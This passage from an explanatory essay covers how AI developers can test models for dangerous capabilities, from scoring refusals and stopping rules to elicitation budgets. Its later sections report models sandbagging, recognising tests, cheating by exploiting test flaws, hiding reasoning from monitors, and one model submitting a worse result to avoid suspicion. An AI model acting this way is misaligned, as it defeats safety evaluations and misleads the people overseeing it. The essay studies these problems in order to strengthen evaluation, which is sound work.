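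The software had also recorded 71 refusals by one model, DeepSeek-R1, as wrong answers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this mistake alone could clear a model. In the example of Wald's test, twenty refusals recorded as failures would clear a model that never tried the task. Cacioli recommends reporting the number of such non-answers and removing them before scoring. If that leaves too few real attempts to conclude anything, the developer should get a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

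### Many attempts at one task

Running one task three hundred times gives a good estimate of how often the model succeeds at that task, but little information about the rest of the domain. Suppose a model can always do 10% of the hacking tasks in some domain and can never do the rest. If the developer picks one task at random and runs the model on it 299 times, there is a 90% chance that every attempt fails. If the developer instead picks 29 different tasks at random and runs the model once on each, there is a 95% chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

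Real models are less extreme, but attempts at the same task still share its difficulty, its wording and usually the same supporting software. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the results of attempts at the same task. With n attempts in total and m at each task, the evidence is worth roughly this many independent attempts:

- n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose a developer runs 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks and ρ is 0.5 (invented figures). The 300 attempts then give about as much information as 37 independent ones. If they all fail, the developer can rule out an average success rate above about 8%, whereas 300 independent failures would rule out anything above about 1%. Using 300 different tasks would be better, but a good test of hacking or laboratory skill may take weeks to build.

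Small sets of tasks are a weakness even when the developer repeats each task many times. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all similar ones, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 52% to 96%, and repeating the same 15 scenarios would barely narrow it.

Repeated attempts are more useful when the developer wants to know about one particular task. Under METR's template, evaluators look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do. If they chose such a task well, several hundred serious but failed attempts are strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A larger computing budget for each attempt can also raise the success rate, which bears on the later question of whether a negative result reflects full effort.

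### Why one success can matter more than the average

Someone trying to break into a computer system can run a model many times and may need only one success. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 299 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Most benchmarks report an average, so this model would score 1%, which looks like failure. Evaluators therefore sometimes report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

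A 1% success rate is more dangerous when the user can easily tell a success from a failure. An attacker usually knows within minutes whether an attack on a computer worked, whereas somebody following a model's instructions for growing a virus may spend weeks on each attempt and still not know what went wrong. A 1% rate is therefore probably more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology, and a developer should run more test attempts on tasks where the attacker loses little by failing.

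A single success can also be an error. Cacioli's software accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones, and a model may reach the right output by exploiting a flaw in the test. A person should therefore check any success before the developer acts on it. Successes are rare here, so checking them all takes little work. A random sample of the failures is also worth checking, since the software may have missed a success.

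### Adaptive evaluation of language models

Evaluators have recently started applying these methods to language models, mainly to reduce computing costs. *Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, a program Pilditch developed at the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a range that should contain the model's true average score with 97% probability. It stops once the range is less than 5 percentage points wide.

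Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and 10 attempts per question. He ran each test to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%, with an average of 81%. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were larger on tests with graded scores than on pass-or-fail tests, because each graded score carries more information.

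The ranges are less reliable than they look. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, ranges contained the true value only about 80% of the time, instead of the intended 94%. Pilditch also acknowledges that the nine tests treated repeated attempts at the same question as separate evidence, which made the sample seem larger than it was.

A rule that stops when the average is precise can also stop too early when successes are rare, because a long run of failures makes the average look very certain. Pilditch therefore added a safeguard. When the estimated success rate is very low, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether to stop.

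He tested this on a simulated model that succeeded in 0.65% of its attempts. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the success rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 and estimated 0.8%. If attempts are independent, a model with a 0.65% success rate has a 46% chance of no successes in 120 attempts but only a 0.3% chance in 910. For someone looking for rare dangerous successes, that reduction matters more than the change in the estimate.

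Optstop's default settings may not give the same protection. In that simulation, the safeguard applied to estimated success rates below 10%, but by default it applies only below 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it. Evaluators who use optstop to look for dangerous capabilities should probably raise that threshold.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a method from clinical trials to the records of 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points either way cut the cost of testing by 80%. Stopping when further questions added little precision cut it by 44%.

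Arviv and colleagues used group sequential testing, which also corrects for repeated looks at the data. If an evaluator checks a comparison five times as the results come in, and stops as soon as any check is significant at the 5% level, the false positive rate rises to about 14%. To correct for this, Arviv and colleagues applied the same stricter standard at every check. For five equally spaced checks, that standard is about the 1.6% level.

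For dangerous capabilities, repeated looks can bias the result in the other direction. A developer that wants to release a model could keep checking the score and stop when it happens to fall below the cut-off. Writing down the stopping rule before the test prevents this if outsiders can check that the developer followed it.

The correction assumes that the observations are independent and numerous enough for their average to follow a bell curve. Neither assumption suits a test with 15 tasks and a success rate near zero. For such tests, the exact calculations behind Simon's designs and Wald's test are safer.

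Other methods save effort by choosing the most informative questions for each model. Pilditch cites work that cut the number of questions by up to 90% this way. But such methods usually need data on how earlier models answered each question, which a new test for a dangerous capability may not have. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, also cautions that the savings from early stopping depend on difficulty.

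These large savings all come from estimating averages on general benchmarks, where an error of two points hardly matters, rather than from testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. The methods should still be useful for the first-stage screen. A developer can stop testing early when a model is clearly above the cut-off, refer it to the experts, and use the saved computing power to give more attempts to models that appear to be failing.

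### How stable a pass or fail is

Stopping early means basing the verdict on fewer results, so it can change more easily. Suppose a model would correctly answer 55% of all possible questions of some type, and the cut-off is 60%. On a random set of 100 questions, it has an 18% chance of scoring 60 or more. With 400 questions, its chance of reaching the cut-off falls to about 2.5%. A model that would answer 30% correctly would almost never reach the cut-off, even with only 100 questions.

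Cacioli measured this kind of instability for a different property of models, whether their stated confidence is related to their accuracy. Twenty models answered 452 two-choice questions and decided after each one whether to keep or withdraw their answer. Cacioli classified each model's decisions as valid, invalid or indeterminate, depending mainly on whether the model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. When he repeated the classification on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time, and the least stable model received it 27% of the time.

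Cacioli has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that verdicts were stable with 100 to 150 questions. The number of wrong answers matters more than the number of questions, because one of the main checks uses only wrong answers. It takes between 35 and 139 wrong answers to show that a model keeps nearly all of them, and half of the models gave fewer than 35 in the whole test.

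Cacioli studied confidence rather than a dangerous capability, and settled some of the rules after seeing the data. But a test for rare successes has the same problem in reverse. A developer should choose the number of attempts based on how many successes it expects from a model just over the threshold. If it expects only one or two, the verdict will depend largely on luck, no matter how many attempts fail.

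Cacioli's indeterminate category is also worth copying. Like the middle band in double sampling, it lets an evaluator ask for more evidence before passing or failing the model. A developer that adopts it should set a limit on the extra attempts and refer any model that is still indeterminate at the limit to the experts. Otherwise, the developer could keep testing until the model happened to pass.

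## Making sure a negative result reflects full effort

Extra attempts help only if each one gives the model a real chance to succeed. A developer can run a model 300 times on a hacking task and record 300 failures because the testing software cut every run short or gave the model no way to test its code. The calculations so far have assumed a fixed sensitivity, but an AI test becomes more sensitive as testers put in more effort and as new elicitation methods are developed.

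A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a computer and a person confirms it, the model can do this under the test's conditions. If it fails, the tester may not have tried hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, agree with OpenAI that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. They cite a test of exploiting a common type of memory flaw, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first scored only 5%. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it scored 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

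In the invented example, suppose half-hearted effort makes the cheap screen catch 6 dangerous cases instead of 9, while its specificity stays at 0.80. Then 4 of its 76 negatives (5.3%) are misses, well above the 1.7% at which a case is worth referring. With full effort, the miss rate among negatives is below that threshold, but the records show both kinds of result as "negative". The total cost of the scheme rises from 11,400 units to 24,750, almost entirely because of the extra misses.

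### Heart tests that need effort

Doctors have the same problem with tests that strain the body. In an exercise electrocardiogram (ECG), the patient does steadily harder exercise on a treadmill while electrodes record the heart's electrical activity. A partly blocked artery may carry enough blood when the heart is at rest but too little when it is working hard, so a patient who stops early can have a normal trace despite the blockage.

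Cardiologists usually judge the effort by heart rate. The common target is 85% of the predicted maximum, which they usually take to be 220 minus the patient's age, so a 60-year-old has to reach 136 beats a minute. *Prognostic value of coronary risk factors*, a study of candidates for liver transplants, counted a test as positive if part of the trace shifted by 1 mm at any time after exercise began, and as negative only if there was no such shift and the patient had reached 85%. Every other test was indeterminate. Hawthorne, Johri and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Assessment in Dobutamine Stress Echocardiography*, call the equivalent result "non-diagnostic" in a test that uses a drug to speed up the heart.

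How inconclusive results are counted can change a test's apparent accuracy a great deal. *Diagnostic and prognostic comparison of stress electrocardiogram, cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Bisaccia, Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) covers 580 British patients who had an exercise ECG and then an X-ray of the arteries, whatever the ECG had shown. The ECG was positive in 43.3%, negative in 12.6% and inconclusive in 44.1%. Tests were inconclusive either because the patient's effort was inadequate or because the change in the trace was too small to count. With inconclusive tests counted as negative, the ECG found about 153 of the 224 patients with a serious narrowing, a sensitivity of 68.3%.

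Bisaccia and colleagues also report that the negative predictive value rose when they excluded inconclusive tests. This implies that at least 56 of the 71 missed patients were in the inconclusive group and sensitivity among the remaining patients was above 90%. A hospital that quoted the higher negative predictive value while sending patients with inconclusive tests home would badly mislead them.

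The 85% target is a poor measure of effort. *Target Heart Rate Formulas for Exercise Stress Testing* (Almaadawy, Uretsky and colleagues, 2024) calls it "likely arbitrary". People of the same age can differ by 20 to 30 beats a minute in their true maximum heart rate, and some heart drugs lower it. A better measure compares the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out with the oxygen they use. Pinkstaff, Peberdy and colleagues used it in 238 patients and found that only about half of those who had reached 85% were making a maximal effort.

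About 40% of laboratories nevertheless use the target as the main reason to end the test. In one study that Almaadawy and colleagues review, patients could continue for an average of 3.5 minutes after reaching it. The shift in their traces averaged 1.2 mm at the target, barely enough to count as positive, and 2.3 mm at peak exercise. Laboratories that stop at the target are treating a minimum standard of effort as a stopping point, and AI testers could easily do the same.

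Doctors can measure how close a patient is to their physical maximum, but nobody knows where the maximum is for an AI model.

### Three results instead of two

An AI developer can copy the cardiologists' rule by recording one of three results. The probabilities below come from the invented example.

| Result | When to record it | Chance of being over the threshold | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The score reaches the cut-off, at any level of effort | 25% to 33% | Expert test |
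| Negative with adequate effort | The score is below the cut-off and the effort met a standard set in advance | 1.4% | None until the next test is due |
| Inadequate | The score is below the cut-off and the effort fell short | 5.3% | Repeat with more effort, then refer if still inadequate |

A success with little effort counts in full, because more effort would not undo it. However, it must occur under conditions that a real attacker could create, so a success that depended on hints from the examiner would not count.

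The developer should try a stronger test before calling in the experts, since sending them all 76 negatives obtained without full effort would mean testing everything. Some heart clinics use a stronger test when patients can't exercise hard enough. *New Exercise-Dipyridamole Combined Test for Nuclear Cardiology in Insufficient Effort* (Vidal Cortinas, Beretta et al., 2015) describes giving these patients a drug while they are still exercising, then scanning their hearts.

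Sending on only the inadequate results would be a mistake. Bisaccia and colleagues calculated what would happen if doctors accepted every clear ECG result and gave MRI scans only to patients with inconclusive ones. Sensitivity would be higher than if everyone were scanned (91.9% versus 86.8%), but specificity would be lower (66.0% versus 86.6%), largely because nobody would check the ECG's false positives. The invented developer avoids this by sending positives to the experts as well.

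### How much a bigger budget adds

The most detailed evidence on effort in AI testing comes from hacking tasks. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write in each attempt. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from raising their limits far above the usual level. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed a model's earlier work so that the model could keep going.

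AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models productively used token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

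*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect in other fields. The researchers gave each model five attempts per task, let it submit many answers, and compared its results at the usual budget and at a larger one. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain in percentage points |
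|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable because some budgets rose far more than others and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a budget over 600 times larger made almost no difference on HealthBench, so no single correction would work for every test. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. A developer therefore has more reason to distrust a negative result from a low-budget test of hacking than one from a low-budget set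 of biology questions.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A low token limit affects the longest tasks first. In AISI's hacking tests and METR's software tests, models needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

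AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some purposes because it wants task lengths that it can measure and compare across models. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but a developer should not use it to conclude that a model cannot carry out a 20-hour attack.

### Training a model to do its worst

A larger budget doesn't help if the model refuses to answer or was never taught to use the right tools. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with a web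 browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

In biology the difference was large. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%, so the zero did not reflect a lack of knowledge. However, the model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

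The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried three other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They attribute the difference between the two fields mainly to refusals and web access, which accounted for most of the gain in biology. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and the hacking version didn't try to use its browser in 74% of attempts.

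OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area. This negative result is much stronger than one from a failed question set, because OpenAI had tried several ways to overturn it. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software was simple, and a later attacker could improve both.

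Before these studies, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, web browsing and supporting software. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The review covered older models and ran no experiments of its own, so its figures are a poor guide to the gains available today.

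### What counts as adequate effort

A useful standard for adequate effort is the effort a plausible attacker could make, since no test could get everything out of a model that anyone ever could. OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse by people, if the evaluators are better than the attackers. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a hostile state, and would lose much of their advantage if somebody stole the model's weights. They also consider the standard unsuitable for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities the evaluators never found.

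Such effort would make the screen more expensive, but the invented example leaves room for that. The gate there costs 850 units less per 100 cases than giving every case the expert test, so the screen can cost up to 9.5 units per case before the gate stops saving money. If an expert test costs $1 million, as assumed earlier, that is $190,000 per case. Some parts of an adequate effort would use much more of that amount than others.

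The developer should first remove refusals. It can train one non-refusing version of each model and use it in every risk area and at both stages. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though this could still be a large sum for a leading model. The developer can save money by counting the ordinary model's refusals before training a special version. Only one of the four main biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used provoked many refusals, so a screen of harmless-looking questions may not need a special version. OpenAI already tests versions that almost never refuse, so the extra cost to a company like that should be small.

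The best available tools are expensive to build, but the developer can share them among all the models it tests in the same area. It also has to keep them up to date, and can compare old tools with new ones by running an old, well-studied model with both. If the model scores much higher with the new tools, negative results from the old ones were probably unreliable. Wallace and colleagues assumed that training a model specifically to be dangerous would cost millions of dollars. That is as much as the expert test costs, so this training belongs in the second stage unless the developer plans to publish the weights.

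Evaluators can raise the computing budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model's score curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. By that standard, none of the ten models they examined on 71 hacking tasks had a flat curve at 50 million tokens. The standard is strict, because with five attempts at each task, two successes during the last doubling, out of 355 attempts, are enough for a curve to count as still rising.

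A flat curve can also be misleading, because a limit on turns or time can stop a model from using its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that one older model's score had flattened on The Last Ones, probably because the model lacked the skill, while the newest model's score had flattened at a high level. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early but later models generally kept improving, so a developer can't assume that a budget that was large enough last year is still large enough.

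If the curve keeps rising, the developer can estimate how large a budget would bring the model to the cut-off. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the trend continued, the model would reach a cut-off of 40% at about 180 million tokens. A serious attacker could afford that, so the negative result would be inadequate. The developer could accept a negative if the necessary budget were far beyond any attacker's means, but it should be cautious about long extrapolations, especially since the price of tokens tends to fall.

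Computing costs are a weak objection at these budgets. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, a small fraction of the $190,000. If costs rose in proportion to the budget, a limit of 1 billion tokens would bring that total to about $71,000. It would exceed $400,000 if every attempt were as expensive as AISI's most expensive one. The objection therefore has some force for tasks that would take a person weeks, but the developer could reserve the largest budgets for those tasks.

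Irregular has proposed calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls and then rises as the budget grows, and AISI suggests that evaluators could use the lowest point to avoid overspending. This is a good way to estimate what an efficient attacker would spend. It is less suitable for clearing a model, because an attacker who badly wants to break into one particular system may keep going long after the cost per success has started to rise.

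Evaluators also have to find out why the model failed. Wallace and colleagues found that their hacking model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Better software might fix some of these problems. A model can also fail before it gets to use the skill being tested. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office network on the way. The result is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

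Nobody can read all of an attempt that used tens of millions of tokens, but software can find the point where each attempt stalled, and a person can check a sample. If none of 59 randomly chosen failures had a trivial cause, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all failures did. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 30 hours. That is practical for each serious candidate for clearance, but probably not for every minor version of a model.

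### Leaving a margin for later gains

Finally, an adequate effort leaves a margin for methods that nobody has tried yet. In 2024 Anthropic described the risk of substantial under-elicitation, or getting much less from a model than it can do, as low. A member of its alignment stress-testing team then wrote, more precisely, that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that even better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them.

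That argument is reasonable when the distance is large, and it saves work because a developer can clear a very weak model without perfecting the test. But the developer needs some idea of how much the score could rise with better elicitation. An increase from 5% to 71% would erase most margins. The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic was less certain in its judgement about Claude Mythos 5, which left little room for a low score to be an underestimate.

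A developer could set the margin by retesting its older models with current tools and budgets and measuring how far their scores have risen since they were first tested. If scores typically rise 20 points in the time between tests, it should set the cut-off 20 points below the score that would worry it. Some models will improve more than that, so a cautious developer would use one of the largest past rises instead. Gains after release are also a reason to test again.

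The objection about cost is strongest for the margin. Lowering the invented cut-off from 60 to 40 sends 28 more cases to the experts and adds about 1,400 units to the testing bill, or $28 million at the assumed prices, while fifty-million-token tests of all 100 cases would cost about $360,000. The lower cut-off still reduces the total cost, but a developer short of experts should look first for savings in the margin. If the developer uses more computing and better tools now, later methods will probably have less left to find, and it can justify a smaller margin. A developer that spends less on the screen will need a wider margin and more expert time.

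## Testing when the model or its developer can influence the result

A safety margin allows for testers falling short by accident. It gives less protection when a low score would benefit the model or the company testing it.

Researchers who use screening statistics assume that a test's errors don't come from anyone trying to influence the result. A stool test, for example, misses some cancers because they aren't bleeding that week. Researchers can therefore measure the test's sensitivity in one group of patients and expect a similar figure in the next. They can't expect this if some of the people or systems under test are trying to get a particular result. Sensitivity measured on cooperative cases doesn't apply to uncooperative ones, which may include the most dangerous.

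Suppose 3 of the 10 dangerous models in the invented example sandbag, meaning they strategically perform below their ability, and both tests miss them. The scheme then misses 4.3 dangerous cases instead of 1.9, and its total cost rises from 11,400 units to about 23,400. Giving every case the expert test would make the total even higher, about 25,750, because the experts would miss the same three models. A developer that had measured each test's sensitivity on cooperative models would still believe it was 0.90.

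### Polygraph screening of employees

Governments have long used the polygraph to screen people who have a strong reason to beat it. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. In 2003 the US Department of Energy was using it to look for spies among staff at its laboratories.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated how well polygraph screening could work among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than anyone could expect of a real polygraph. The index is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

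| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first cut-off, only 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The second cut-off classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but lets 8 of the 10 spies through. Passing at the second cut-off is only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since it lowers the chance that they are one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

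Most of this difficulty comes from looking for something rare, so it is milder in AI if dangerous models are more common than spies. If 10% of models were dangerous, a figure invented for illustration, about 36% of those that failed the first cut-off would be dangerous.

Deliberate countermeasures are a separate problem. The Council noted that people can consciously alter every response the polygraph measures, and that in some laboratory conditions this apparently lets a liar pass. It didn't know whether a liar could fool an examiner trained to detect countermeasures. The Council was most concerned about people who pose major security threats and have the motive and resources to learn countermeasures, and it concluded that effective countermeasures could seriously undermine any value the screening had. If half of the 8 spies caught at the first cut-off learned to pass, the agency would catch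 4 and still have to investigate the same 1,598 loyal employees.

The published accuracy figures couldn't show how well the test would detect the spies whom the agencies wanted to find, because the studies mainly tested people unlike them. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which volunteers have little to lose. The Council also limited its conclusion to people without training in countermeasures.

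The Council also pointed out that doctors usually have a more accurate test to give after a positive screen, but polygraph examiners don't. It advised agencies to use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate in detail, and warned that too much faith in the test could lead them to relax other security measures. AI developers do have an expert test as a follow-up, but a sandbagging model may defeat that too.

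### Models that recognise a test

To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published measurements of how often models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covered this work, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one experimental model's training.

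The researchers also found that covert behaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test from the models' reasoning, and less common when they inserted such remarks. This suggests that a model's belief about whether it is in a test can change the result. The tests measured how models choose to behave, so they aren't evidence that models hide dangerous abilities.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may not mention it. The rate of such remarks also depends heavily on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hobbhahn put it at 1% or 2%, while *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to a third in one set of Apollo's tests.

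Li and colleagues measured the ability more directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were tests. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. A figure of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered these figures by up to 0.08. Because Li and colleagues asked the models outright, the figures don't measure how often a model considers unasked whether it is being tested, or acts on its answer.

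The best of these models, at 0.89, is about as good at spotting tests as the Council's hypothetical polygraph is at spotting spies, so the same arithmetic applies. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a model that picked out 80% of the tests might also mistake around 200 real conversations for tests for each one it got right. If it underperformed whenever it thought it was being tested, ordinary users would get a lot of bad work, which the developer might notice. This is less reassuring for dangerous-capability tests, because few users ask about those subjects and tests may make up a much larger share of the conversations about them.

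### A blind exercise in detecting sandbagging

People who are looking for sandbagging can still miss it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise led by AISI in which one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three performed normally, although some had harmless quirks that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

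The second team could not train the models during its first 160 person-hours, and it classified one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 hours in which it could train them, and classified two correctly.

| Stage of the exercise | Sandbagging models detected | Normal models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

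The only model that the team recommended for deployment in the first stage was a sandbagger. In the second stage, the team caught that model but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. If these were the test's true error rates, it would be worse than guessing. But with only two sandbaggers, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate that rate.

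Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the exercise, so the result for that model comes from later work. The same training sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell them from sandbagging models.

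A developer screening for dangerous capabilities can tolerate that confusion, because it mainly needs to know what the model can do. If the score reaches the cut-off after training, the model should go to the experts whether or not it was sandbagging before.

Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to sandbag for an experiment may be easier to unlock than models that came to sandbag in some other way. The method also needs correct answers to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply these for an undiscovered kind of attack.

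### When cheating raises the score

A model's behaviour can also make it look more capable than it is. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

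| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer noted in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that the usual rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

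None of the scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes rewards the wrong skill in most fields, but in cybersecurity, finding and exploiting a flaw in the testing software may be evidence of the ability the developer is looking for.

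If a developer had set a cut-off of 40 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's usual rule and over it by either of the other two, so a developer that chose the rule after seeing the scores could choose the result. It would be better to treat an attempt in which the model cheated as inadequate, like a heart test that the patient stopped early, and run it again after fixing the task. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may also help. If a model still cheats too often for the developer to get a usable score, the model should go to the experts.

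### Evidence that current models sandbag unprompted

Anthropic checked its own dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging for the July 2026 *System card* for Claude Opus 5. It sampled 850 transcripts from tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and an AI grader flagged 18 as at least slightly concerning. In 16 of these, the model found a way to score more points but did not use it because it regarded this as gaming the test. The other two contained odd decisions about how to answer biology questions. Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

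*Sandbagging*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found one possible case of strategic underperformance in an earlier audit of 1,000 transcripts. The model had obtained an unfairly good result and then submitted a worse one. Its stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, and it gave no sign of wanting to escape safeguards by appearing weak.

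In September, Anthropic reported in the *System card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. It also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks without detection. Anthropic took these abilities as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

Anthropic's reviewers found no sandbagging in 850 transcripts, which would rule out a rate above about 0.35% at 95% confidence if they could recognise every case. They probably can't, since Anthropic describes its audit as lightweight and AISI's team missed a sandbagger after a much closer examination. A model may also think about a test without writing anything down. Anthropic has a tool that translates Opus 5's internal activity into short descriptions. In one accounting task, these descriptions referred to a lenient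 grader, although neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, so a run of clean audits is hard to interpret.

The evidence so far suggests that current models don't sandbag these tests often or clumsily enough for developers to notice an effect on the results. It is weak evidence against skilled sandbagging, and most of it comes from a company examining its own models. This weakness matters only for negative results, because sandbagging lowers scores. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench can't have been an underestimate, but sandbagging could have contributed to Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel weapons.

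### When the developer prefers a negative

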